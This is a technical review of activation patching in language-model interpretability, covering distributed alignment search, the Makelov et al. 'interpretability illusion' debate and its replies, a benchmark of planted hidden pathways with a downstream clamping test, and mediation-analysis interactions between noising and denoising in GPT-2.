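A patch can have a larger effect than any of the random-direction patches, keep that effect on new prompts, and still act through a pathway that the model does not use on natural inputs. The risk is greatest when the experimenter patches only part of a component's activation and selects that part by training.

### Patching along a direction

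Overwriting a whole attention head or MLP layer replaces everything it computed, whether or not it bears on the claim. Many researchers believe that models represent features as directions in activation space, which need not line up with single neurons, so they often patch one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. Let a be the component's activation in the current run, a′ its activation in the source run (the run that supplies the new value), and v a vector of length 1. The patched activation is

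a + (v·a′ − v·a) v

The dot products v·a and v·a′ measure how far each activation extends along v. The patch replaces v·a with v·a′ and leaves the activation unchanged in all directions perpendicular to v. Patching a subspace does the same for several mutually perpendicular directions at once.

A model's activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so an experimenter cannot try directions one at a time. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns the direction by gradient descent. The experimenter first chooses a variable that the model might represent, such as whether the repeated name comes first or second in the sentence, and predicts what the model would answer if that variable took its value from another prompt. Training then adjusts v so that patching along it produces the predicted answers as often as possible. The usual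 score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of patches after which the model gives the predicted answer. Because training depends only on the final answer, it can find any direction that produces that answer, including one the model does not normally use.

### How two inert directions combine into an effective one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen in a tiny network. The network turns an input x into the hidden state h = (x, 0, x) and computes its output as

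y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third coordinate carries the input to the output. The first coordinate also holds the input, but its weight is zero, so it cannot affect the output. The second has a weight of 2 but equals zero on every input.

Suppose the current input is 1 and the source input is 5, and the experimenter patches along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third coordinate.

1. The source state (5, 0, 5) extends 5/√2 along v, and the current state (1, 0, 1) extends 1/√2.
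2. The difference between them, 4/√2, multiplied by v gives (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding this to the current state gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5, exactly the source's answer.

For any pair of inputs x and x′, the patched state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is x′.

| Patch from input 5 into input 1 | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
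| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second coordinates together | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate causally disconnected, because no value of it changes the output. They call the second dormant, because its values on natural inputs don't change the output but other values would. A direction that mixes them differs between the two inputs because of the first coordinate and can change the output because of the second.

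Patching the first two coordinates together does not change the output, even though v lies in the plane they span. The plane also contains the direction (−1, 1, 0)/√2. On natural inputs, the part of the state along v adds x to the output and the part along this other direction subtracts x, so they cancel. Patching both coordinates replaces both parts, so they still cancel, but a patch along v replaces only the first part, which changes the output.

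If v mixes the two coordinates at an angle α, the patch moves the dormant coordinate by cos α · sin α times the difference between the inputs. This factor reaches its maximum of one half when v weights the two coordinates equally, so a search for the strongest effect should end there.

### The layer-8 MLP in the indirect-object task

Every MLP layer in GPT-2 small has many causally disconnected directions. A matrix turns the activations of the layer's 3,072 neurons into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activations therefore have no effect on the stream. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, and the rest form its row space.

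Makelov and colleagues looked for the position signal that the S-Inhibition Heads, in layers 7 and 8, send to the Name Mover Heads, in layers 9 and 10. The layer 8 MLP sits between them, and Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to train one direction in this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream just after it, both at the last token. They tested the directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template that did not occur in training.

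The table gives the average fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value. At 100% the model no longer favours either name, and above that it tends to favour the wrong one. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from everything later in the network, so the split there is between the part that the Name Mover Heads' queries depend on and the rest.

| Site | Patch | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
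|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8 | Trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP layer 8 | Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP layer 8 | Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| MLP layer 8 | All neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream | Trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream | The part the queries depend on | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream | The rest | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Residual stream | Whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

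The direction in the MLP layer behaves like (1, 1, 0)/√2. Its null-space part has length 0.65 and its row-space part 0.75, close to the predicted even mix. Removing the null-space part eliminates most of the direction's effect, although that part has no effect alone. Patching all the neurons slightly strengthens the correct answer. The null-space part also separates the two name orders much more clearly than the row-space part does. Before the patch, the layer's output hardly differed between the two name orders along the direction that the Name Mover Heads' attention depends on, but it differed greatly afterward.

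The direction in the residual stream passes the same tests. Makelov and colleagues also used the Name Mover Heads' attention scores to compute the direction that would shift the heads' attention most. Its cosine similarity with the trained direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors.

The conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues' *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024), adds an experiment. They passed the MLP layer's input through a second layer with random weights, trained a direction in that layer's neurons, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. This lowered the logit difference more than the direction in the real layer did. The random layer had learned nothing about names, so the direction's success reflects the layer's position in the network, not what the layer computes.

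### Factual recall and weight editing

The pattern was stronger in factual recall. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL knows, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and trained a direction in the MLP neurons for each pair. Patching along this direction often made the model give the other fact's answer. Patching along only the row-space part of the direction, or patching all the neurons, had almost no effect.

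This result may also explain why Hase and colleagues could rewrite facts in layers where causal tracing found little sign of them. The editing method adds a fixed vector to the MLP layer's output, scaled by how strongly the neurons' activation matches a key for the subject. A patch along a direction v has the same form, because it takes a difference along v and adds a vector to the output in proportion to it. Makelov and colleagues prove that for every such patch, some weight edit gives the layer the same output at the patched token. An edit can therefore detect the subject through a disconnected direction and write the new answer through a dormant one, whether or not the layer stores the fact. Makelov and colleagues also approximated real edits by interventions on one direction. After they removed the null-space part, the interventions achieved less than 0.1% of the possible rise in the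 new answer's probability.

Makelov and colleagues expect this problem wherever an MLP layer lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream, even if the layer plays no part in the task. The layer's neurons receive the signal, so some direction in their activations tracks it. The layer can write almost any vector to the stream, so another direction can produce a similar signal. The argument is plausible and the random-weight experiment supports it, but Makelov and colleagues call it informal and tested it on only two tasks.

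### Checks for a trained direction

Makelov and colleagues' experiments suggest several checks on a direction that seems to work.

- Remove the part that cannot affect later layers and patch along what remains, rescaled to length 1. A sharp drop in the effect suggests a dormant pathway.
- Patch the whole component. If one direction has a much larger effect than the whole, the rest of the activation normally cancels it.
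- Compare how widely natural prompts spread along the null-space part and the row-space part. A row-space part that barely varies is dormant.
- Search in the residual stream and not inside an MLP layer. Every update at a token position passes through the stream, so no earlier component can carry the signal around the patch at that position.
- Find out which components write to the direction on natural prompts. For the direction in the residual stream, only the S-Inhibition Heads wrote differently for the two name orders, as the circuit predicts.

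### Whether these cases are illusions

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), several of the researchers who developed DAS reject the word "illusion". In their view, Makelov and colleagues had discovered facts about how networks represent information, which a good method should find. Natural activations vary along null-space directions all the time because training does not remove that variation, so a faithful direction can easily have a large null-space part.

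To show this, they applied the row-space check to the third coordinate of the toy network, (0, 0, 1), which both sides accept as faithful. Removing its null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and by their calculation patching along this keeps only 20% of the effect, so the check would reject the right answer. But the patching formula needs a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. Rescaled, it becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it has the full effect. However, the rescaled check also passes the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which reduces to the same vector. With a single output, the row space has only one dimension, so every direction that affects the output will pass. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the check works in an MLP layer with a 768-dimensional row space.

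Wu and colleagues also argue that finding a direction that flips 4% of answers amounts to finding nothing. They point out that the logit difference can halve without any change in behaviour, for example when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true when the model is nearly undecided, but on this task a fall of 46.7% reduces the odds of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1, which is a large effect for one direction at one token.

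Their experiments also show why flipped answers are a poor test of a single component. They trained directions in individual heads of layer 8, and every head scored 0%, including 8.6 and 8.10, which belong to the S-Inhibition group and carry information about the names' positions. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that a component lacks this information.

Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. A direction trained on one pair of facts only has to make the model give the source's answer, and many directions can probably do that. Wu and colleagues would train on many examples and test on others. Makelov and colleagues partly accept this point in the conference version, writing that the effect seems strongest when training overfits a small dataset. But overfitting does not explain the indirect-object result, because they measured it on new names and a new template.

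The two groups mostly agree about the measurements but differ on what a successful patch is evidence for. When Wu and colleagues repeated the indirect-object experiment, their trained direction flipped 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer's neurons, and they also concluded that the layer holds almost no information about the names' positions. The patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 supports the claim that a direction can control the output, but not the claim that the network uses that direction to compute its answer, because the second coordinate is zero on every input. Most interpretability papers are meant to support the second claim, and for them "illusion" is a fair word. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also joined Makelov, Lange and Nanda in writing the conference version of their paper, which keeps the word in its title.

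Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the toy network depend on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the hidden state can make (1, 1, 0)/√2 the faithful direction and make one of the other two directions disconnected and the other dormant. They reply that in a real transformer such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the network.

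### Harmless and harmful departures from natural activations

The state (3, 2, 1) never occurs in the toy network, whose natural states all have the form (t, 0, t). Interventions in real models often produce unnatural states too. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three methods: adding the average difference between two classes of activations, replacing activations with reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, and DAS. They measured the Earth Mover's Distance between intervened and natural activations, which is roughly how far one set of points must move to match another. For all three methods, this distance was greater than the distance between two samples of natural activations. Even patches along a single average direction, which can control behaviour accurately, moved the activations off their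 natural distribution.

A patch that puts the model in an unnatural state can still give a valid result. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) builds on Grant and colleagues' distinction between harmless and pernicious divergence. Harmless divergence lies in directions that the later computation ignores, while pernicious divergence activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected answer by a mechanism the model never uses. Whether a divergence does harm also depends on the claim, because someone who only wants to control the model may not mind how the control works.

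Distance from the natural states alone cannot separate the two kinds. In the toy network, raising the first coordinate from 1 to 101 leaves the output unchanged, although the resulting state, (101, 0, 1), is about 71 units from the nearest natural state. The state (3, 2, 1) is only about 2.4 units from the nearest natural state, yet its output comes from the dormant coordinate.

### Flexible maps can fit any algorithm

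DAS searches only for linear directions. Causal abstraction, the theory behind it, treats an algorithm as an account of a network if a map between them makes interventions on one match interventions on the other. The theory does not require this map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, then under reasonable assumptions one exists between any neural network and any algorithm. Finding an unrestricted map that fits is therefore no evidence about what the network computes.

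When a layer's activations still distinguish every input, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables, and translate any change to those variables into an activation that produces the required output. The map then performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues argue that researchers who give up linearity have no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, while those who keep it rely on an unproven assumption about how models store information. Requiring linearity does not prevent dormant pathways either, since patching a single linear direction was enough to activate one in GPT-2 small.

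### Planting pathways in real models

Nobody knows in advance which patches of an ordinary model succeed for the wrong reason, so researchers could not test methods for catching them. Liu and Chen solved this by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their two tasks were choosing between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

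Each planted unit reads the input of an MLP layer two or four layers after the patched site, at the last token, and computes

unit = max(0, u·z − b)

where z is the normalised input and u is a fixed direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold b slightly above the highest value of u·z on any benchmark prompt. The unit therefore outputs zero on every one of those prompts, and the model's answers to them do not change. An intervention that pushes z past the threshold switches the unit on. If it exceeds the threshold by one standard deviation of u·z, the logit difference moves by about 3.

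They planted 24 units at a time. Half respond to directions in which natural inputs vary a lot, so a patch can reach them by overshooting. The other half respond to directions in which natural inputs hardly vary, as in the toy network. The units come in four families.

| Family | Where the units send their signal | What an experimenter could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Straight to the output | New units that never fire on natural prompts |
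| Hijack | Into one existing neuron | A neuron outside its usual range |
| Distributed | Into 64 existing neurons | Many neurons outside their usual ranges |
| In-range | Into 128 existing neurons, each kept within its usual range | Only an unusual combination of values |

Liu and Chen could tell which patches relied on the pathways by switching the pathways off. They call a patch a wrong-mechanism success if it produces the expected answer only when the pathways are on. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations. These included patches of the whole residual vector, shifts by the average difference between classes, and directions trained with DAS, some of which were scaled up or mixed with random directions.

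### Why distance at the patched site fails

In Liu and Chen's tests, a patched activation's distance from natural ones was a poor guide to whether a successful intervention worked through the wrong mechanism. They measured the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance from the flat region through its 30 nearest neighbours. They then used AUC to score how well each measure identified the wrong-mechanism cases among successful interventions. On the gender task, both measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 for every model, below the chance level of 0.5, and neither exceeded 0.62 on any task.

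Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes were closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. When they included failed interventions and looked for any heavy influence of the pathways, the same measures scored 0.53 to 0.84. Distance from natural activations can therefore help somewhat in detecting whether a patch has disturbed a hidden pathway, but it is of little use in deciding which successes to trust.

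Grant and colleagues proposed a more causal check. It adds the unnatural part of the patched activation to natural prompts and records how much their outputs change. Its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, which is too erratic to rely on.

### The downstream clamping test

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the patched site. It has four steps.

1. On natural prompts, record the usual range of every later MLP neuron at the last token, separately for each answer. The range excludes the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end.
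2. Run the intervention and note the answer.
3. Run it again, but force each of these neurons back to the nearest end of its usual range for that answer whenever it strays outside.
4. Divide the loss in the logit difference by the typical logit difference on natural prompts.

For example, suppose the typical logit difference is 4. A patch makes the model favour "she" by 5 logits, but by only 1 when the later neurons are clamped. The score is (5 − 1)/4 = 1, so unusual activity contributed as much to the logit difference as a natural prompt typically does. A harmless change in directions that later layers ignore scores zero, because it doesn't alter the later neurons.

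The test had an AUC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model for the silent, hijack and distributed families. These scores are less impressive than they look because clamping a silent unit to its natural value of zero is almost the same operation as switching it off, which is how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success. They call these three families a sanity check.

Clamping mostly failed on the in-range family, which is the real test, with AUCs of 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Suppose two neurons each vary between 0 and 1, and natural prompts activate one or the other but never both. A patch that sets both to 1 creates a new state, even though each neuron stays within its range. To catch such combinations, Liu and Chen first replaced each layer's activation with the closest point in the region spanned by its 30 most similar natural activations, and then clamped. This raised the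 AUC to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen. For gender, the AUC was still close to guessing, at 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2.

Small differences between these scores mean little. When Liu and Chen reran one GPT-2 configuration on different hardware, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the AUC of one method changed by 0.21.

### How often trained directions used the planted routes

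Liu and Chen also trained DAS on models that contained the pathways. The table shows the share of DAS's successes in which the pathways supplied more than half of the margin between the two answers. The "visible" columns cover the silent, hijack and distributed families.

| Model | Gender, visible | Gender, in-range | Agreement, visible | Agreement, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 17% | 0–7% | 7% |
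| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 16% | 17–26% | 18% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 6% | 46–47% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 25% | 47–76% | 38% |

On the gender task, training with visible pathways nearly always produced a direction that used them. This happened less often on the agreement task, where the model's natural signal is strong. In GPT-2 small, DAS changed the gender answer in 87% to 91% of cases, nearly always through units that are inactive on every natural prompt in the benchmark, so an experimenter who saw only the success rate would have been badly misled. Even directions trained on the unmodified model often relied on the pathways once Liu and Chen scaled up the patch.

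They also trained DAS without access to the 32 directions along which natural activations vary most or the direction it had found in the unmodified model, because these were most likely to hold the genuine signal. On the gender task in GPT-2 small, between 12% and 26% of patches still succeeded, and when the pathways were visible, all of these successes relied on them. The model had no second representation of gender, although success in a restricted search may look like evidence of one.

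Liu and Chen found a partial remedy in GPT-2 small, which is to penalise a direction during training if it drives later MLP layers away from their natural activity. On the gender task, with the usual search and visible pathways, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on the pathways from at least 98.5% to below 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. With the restricted search, at least 92% of the remaining successes still used the pathways. The penalty therefore helps when a genuine direction is available, but it does not make a restricted search trustworthy.

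Liu and Chen made the planted units easy to reach and powerful, so the benchmark's high percentages show what a search for the strongest effect does when a shortcut exists, not how common hidden pathways are.

### What unmodified models showed

To look for natural hidden pathways, Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to the same four models without planted units and counted the successful interventions that scored above 1. For patches of the whole vector, average-difference shifts and ordinary DAS, these made up at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task. Restricted searches gave mostly the same result. In Pythia-6.9B, with just two directions ruled out (the leading direction of variation and the earlier DAS direction), DAS still changed 24% to 33% of answers on average, and none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. Liu and Chen read this as a sign that the genuine signal extends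 over many directions, a point in favour of Wu and colleagues.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. When the restricted search excluded one leading direction, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task scored above 1, and when it excluded four, 47 of 155 did. On the gender task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these high-scoring cases came from the residual stream at the last token after layer 20, where whole-vector patches produced none and ordinary DAS produced only 2 in 808. Unlike the dormant units in the toy network, the neurons involved are also active on natural prompts, but the patch drove them outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen call these cases only candidates because later layers may react to the clamping itself and inflate the score.

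The low rates elsewhere are weaker evidence than they appear. In the models with planted units, a score above 1 flagged 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes from the visible families but at most 2.6% from the in-range family. If natural hidden pathways mostly consist of unusual combinations of ordinary values, the test would have missed nearly all of them. The test also leaves out attention heads and every token position except the last, and in the two largest models it covers only every second MLP layer.

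The results also don't settle the dispute over the MLP layers in the middle of a circuit. Liu and Chen patched only the residual stream, which is where Makelov and colleagues advise researchers to search. The clamping test might not catch Makelov and colleagues' example anyway. Their patch in layer 8 imitated a signal that the S-Inhibition Heads normally write, so the neurons in later layers could have stayed within their usual ranges even though the signal came from the wrong place.

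## Why one component's measured effect depends on the rest of the network

A patch can act through the model's normal pathway and still give a misleading result, because a component's effect often depends on what the rest of the network is doing. When the counterfactual input names three unrelated people, noising head 9.9 in GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference by about 0.29 on average, while denoising the same head raises it by about 2.58. Both measurements are correct, but they differ because the paths that bypass the head carry clean activations in the noising run and counterfactual ones in the denoising run.

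### Total, direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and aspirin has its own effect on the disease, so it is a mediator. Pearl distinguishes three effects.

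- The total effect compares patients who take the drug with the same patients without it, and lets their aspirin use change as it normally would.
- The natural direct effect is the change when patients take the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it.
- The natural indirect effect is the change when patients do not take the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

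Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but not in general. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two then act on the disease together. The direct effect is zero because the drug is useless without the active protein, and the indirect effect is zero because the protein is useless without the drug. The total effect is nonzero and comes entirely from their combination.

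In a transformer, the input corresponds to the drug, the patched component is the mediator, and the paths that bypass it carry the direct effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied Pearl's definitions to language models in this way, with neurons and attention heads as mediators.

Authors use different names for these effects. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), James Robins and Sander Greenland called the direct effect "pure" in 1992, and Pearl kept their definition but changed the word to "natural". Vaidvanathan and colleagues use both words for indirect effects. Their pure indirect effect is the mediator's effect when the rest of the network runs on the counterfactual input, which Pearl calls the natural indirect effect. Their natural indirect effect is the mediator's effect when the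 rest of the network runs on the clean input. The rest of this section uses Vaidvanathan and colleagues' terms.

### Four runs and the interaction term

Let Y(bypass, component) be the output, for example the logit difference, where each argument is 1 for clean activations and 0 for counterfactual ones. An experimenter can produce all four combinations.

| Run | Bypass | Component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
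| Clean | Clean | Clean | Y(1,1) |
| Noising | Clean | Counterfactual | Y(1,0) |
| Denoising | Counterfactual | Clean | Y(0,1) |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | Y(0,0) |

Noising measures the natural indirect effect, Y(1,1) − Y(1,0). Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, Y(0,1) − Y(0,0). The interaction term is the difference between the two:

interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)

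Rearranging gives Vaidvanathan and colleagues' main result for a single component:

noising effect = pure indirect effect + interaction

The pure direct effect, Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), is the effect of switching the bypass to clean activations while the component stays counterfactual. The total effect, Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), is the sum of the pure indirect effect, the pure direct effect and the interaction. In the drug and protein example, the pure indirect and pure direct effects are both zero, so the interaction equals the total effect.

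The extra measurement takes little compute, because every component shares the same clean and counterfactual runs. Noising all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 146 runs per prompt pair, and adding denoising raises this to 290. But the formula requires a real counterfactual input. The mean of many activations is not the component's value on any one input, so mean ablation does not define a pure indirect effect or an interaction.

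Whether denoising or noising measures a component's "pure" effect depends on which input is the reference. Pearl measures an indirect effect by starting from a reference input and changing only the mediator. This gives the denoising effect if the reference is the counterfactual input, and the noising effect with its sign reversed if the reference is the clean input. Each experiment measures the component's effect with the bypass held in its state on the reference input, and the interaction is the difference between the two results. Treating the counterfactual input as neutral is reasonable when it lacks the behaviour altogether, but harder to justify when the two prompts are mirror images, such as the same sentence with its names swapped.

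### AND gates and OR gates

In the simplest interactions, the output is a logical function of the values carried by a component and its bypass. Suppose both values are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the counterfactual input.

| Rule | Y(1,1) | Y(1,0) | Y(0,1) | Y(0,0) | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
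| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Breaking either input to an AND gate breaks the output, but restoring one input doesn't fix the output while the other is still broken. Restoring either input to an OR gate fixes the output, and breaking one has no effect while the other still works. Heimersheim and Nanda used these two cases to explain why noising and denoising find different components. They suggest that AND structures arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when heads work in parallel, as with redundant backup heads. The interaction term quantifies this distinction, so it can also describe intermediate cases.

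The choice of input pair can remove an interaction. In the toy "Nobel Peace Prize" network, the neuron needs both "Nobel" and "Peace". If the counterfactual input replaces both words, noising the head that copies "Nobel" has an effect of 1 and denoising it has an effect of 0. If it replaces only "Nobel", "Peace" is already in place, so denoising the head also has an effect of 1 and the interaction is zero. This fits Heimersheim and Nanda's advice that a narrow change to the prompt raises the usually low sensitivity of denoising and lowers the usually high sensitivity of noising.

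### What makes the interaction large or small

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that three quantities limit the size of the interaction: how far the change of input moves the component's output, how far it moves the bypass, and how curved the computation after them is. Let δ_M and δ_B be the changes in the component's output and the bypass, and let Ψ be the function that takes the residual stream at that point to the output measure. The four runs correspond to four values of the stream, which form the corners of a parallelogram. The interaction then satisfies

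|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

where curvature means the size of Ψ's matrix of second derivatives. The proof compares slopes. The effect of patching the component depends on how steeply Ψ changes in the direction δ_M. Moving the bypass by δ_B changes that slope only if Ψ is curved, and the accumulated change in slope is the interaction.

In one dimension, suppose the counterfactual stream is 0, the clean component adds 3, and the clean bypass adds 2. If Ψ(z) = z², the four outputs are 25, 4, 9 and 0, in the order of the table of runs above. The noising effect is 25 − 4 = 21 and the denoising effect is 9 − 0 = 9. The interaction is their difference, 12, which equals 3 × 2 × 2 because the second derivative of z² is 2. If Ψ(z) = 5z + 1, the outputs are 26, 11, 16 and 1. Both effects are 15, so the interaction is zero.

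The interaction is zero when Ψ is affine (a linear function plus a constant), when the change of input leaves either the component or the bypass unchanged, or when their effects on the output add. Otherwise, the formula gives only an upper limit on the interaction. If the changes are small and the curvature is moderate, the interaction must be small, but it can also be small when the changes are large.

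Ψ includes the outcome measure, so the choice of measure can create an interaction or reverse its sign. Suppose the logit difference between two names starts at 0, and the component and the bypass each add 2. The logit difference is then 4 with both, 2 with either alone and 0 with neither, so the interaction is zero. As odds, these values become about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and the interaction is about +41. As the probability of the right name out of the two, they become 0.98, 0.88 and 0.5, and the interaction is −0.28. Only the measure differs between the three cases, which is another reason to prefer the logit difference.

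Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched activation of each of six heads in the indirect-object circuit from its clean value to its counterfactual value. The size of the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The interaction was negative for Name Mover Head 9.9 and positive for S-Inhibition Head 8.6.

### Why compiled models show almost none

Transformers that Tracr compiles from known programs come unusually close to meeting the conditions for zero interaction. Tracr stores each program variable in its own set of directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component can therefore produce an interaction only if a later operation combines the component's output with something else that also differs between the inputs, for instance by comparing two counts.

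Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in 129 compiled programs from the InterpBench benchmark. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching the component changed the output. Recovering the right circuit in these models is therefore little evidence that a method can handle interactions, which limits the models' value as positive controls for experiments on trained networks.

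### The no-interaction assumption in the gender bias study

Vig and colleagues found almost no interaction in a trained model. They gave sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" to versions of GPT-2. "She" refers to the nurse if the sentence continues "was caring" and to the farmer if it continues "was screaming". They divided the probability of the continuation that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the other. They then changed "she" to "he".

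To measure a head's indirect effect, they kept the original sentence and gave the head the attention weights it has on the edited sentence. To measure its direct effect, they edited the sentence but kept the head's original weights. The two effects approximately summed to the total effect, which surprised them because the model is so nonlinear.

They traced this to a no-interaction condition, under which a head's new attention weights change the output by the same amount whichever sentence surrounds them. They tested the condition by plotting the change in one surrounding sentence against the change in the other, for every head and every example. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of 0.00 and an R² of 0.78, so on average the surrounding sentence made little difference. But about a fifth of the variation is unexplained, so the condition can fail noticeably for particular heads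 and sentences.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues use their bound to explain the result. Swapping one pronoun barely changes the head or the bypass, so the product of the two changes is small. The small overall effect is also consistent with this explanation. In GPT-2 small, the swap raised the ratio of probabilities by only about 25% on average, and almost any smooth function is close to linear over a small enough change. When Vig and colleagues replaced professions with "man" or "woman" in sentences like "The nurse said that", the ratio rose more than a hundredfold. They did not report the same check of single heads on those sentences, so their evidence supports the assumption only for small effects.

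### How much the two rankings disagree

Researchers often use patching to rank components and keep the top ones as a circuit, so it matters whether noising and denoising give the same order. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings of all attention heads in GPT-2 small using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | What differs between the two inputs | Rank correlation |
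|---|---|---|
| Agreement of subject and verb | One word, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | The names, swapped with each other | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One word that carries gender | 0.603 |
| Completing a range of years with a later year | The last two digits of the first year, replaced by 01 | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | All names, replaced by unrelated ones | 0.509 |

The correlation was lower still in larger models, at 0.15 for the indirect-object task with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and 0.10 for the year task in GPT-2 XL.

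Vaidvanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the two inputs are in meaning. The comparison within the indirect-object task supports this, because the correlation fell from 0.919 to 0.509 when only the counterfactual input changed. The comparison across tasks is less convincing. The year prompts differ only in two digits, yet their correlation is as low as when every name changes. The gender task changes only one word, so its correlation of 0.603 is surprising if a one-word change kept the interaction small for Vig and colleagues. The bound concerns how far the activations move, and the number of changed words is a poor measure of that.

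A low correlation over all heads can also exaggerate how much the two methods disagree in practice. Most heads in a large model have little effect on any one task, so their ranking is close to arbitrary. Comparing the effects of individual heads shows more directly whether the methods disagree about the important ones.

### The heads of the indirect-object circuit

Vaidvanathan and colleagues averaged the effect of each of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit over 1,000 prompt pairs, with unrelated names in each counterfactual prompt. The table shows the effects of ten of these heads in units of logit difference. A positive effect means the head favours the correct name.

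| Head | Group | Pure effect (denoising) | Interaction | Measured effect (noising) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | Name Mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
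| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |
| 11.10 | Negative Name Mover | −0.849 | 0.021 | −0.828 |

All three Name Mover Heads have negative interactions, as in an OR structure. Head 9.9 contributes about 72% of the intact model's average logit difference by denoising but only about 8% by noising, based on the average of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported. Denoising restores the head in a counterfactual run, where little else promotes "Mary". Noising changes the head in a clean run, where several other heads already promote "Mary" and some of them make up for the loss.

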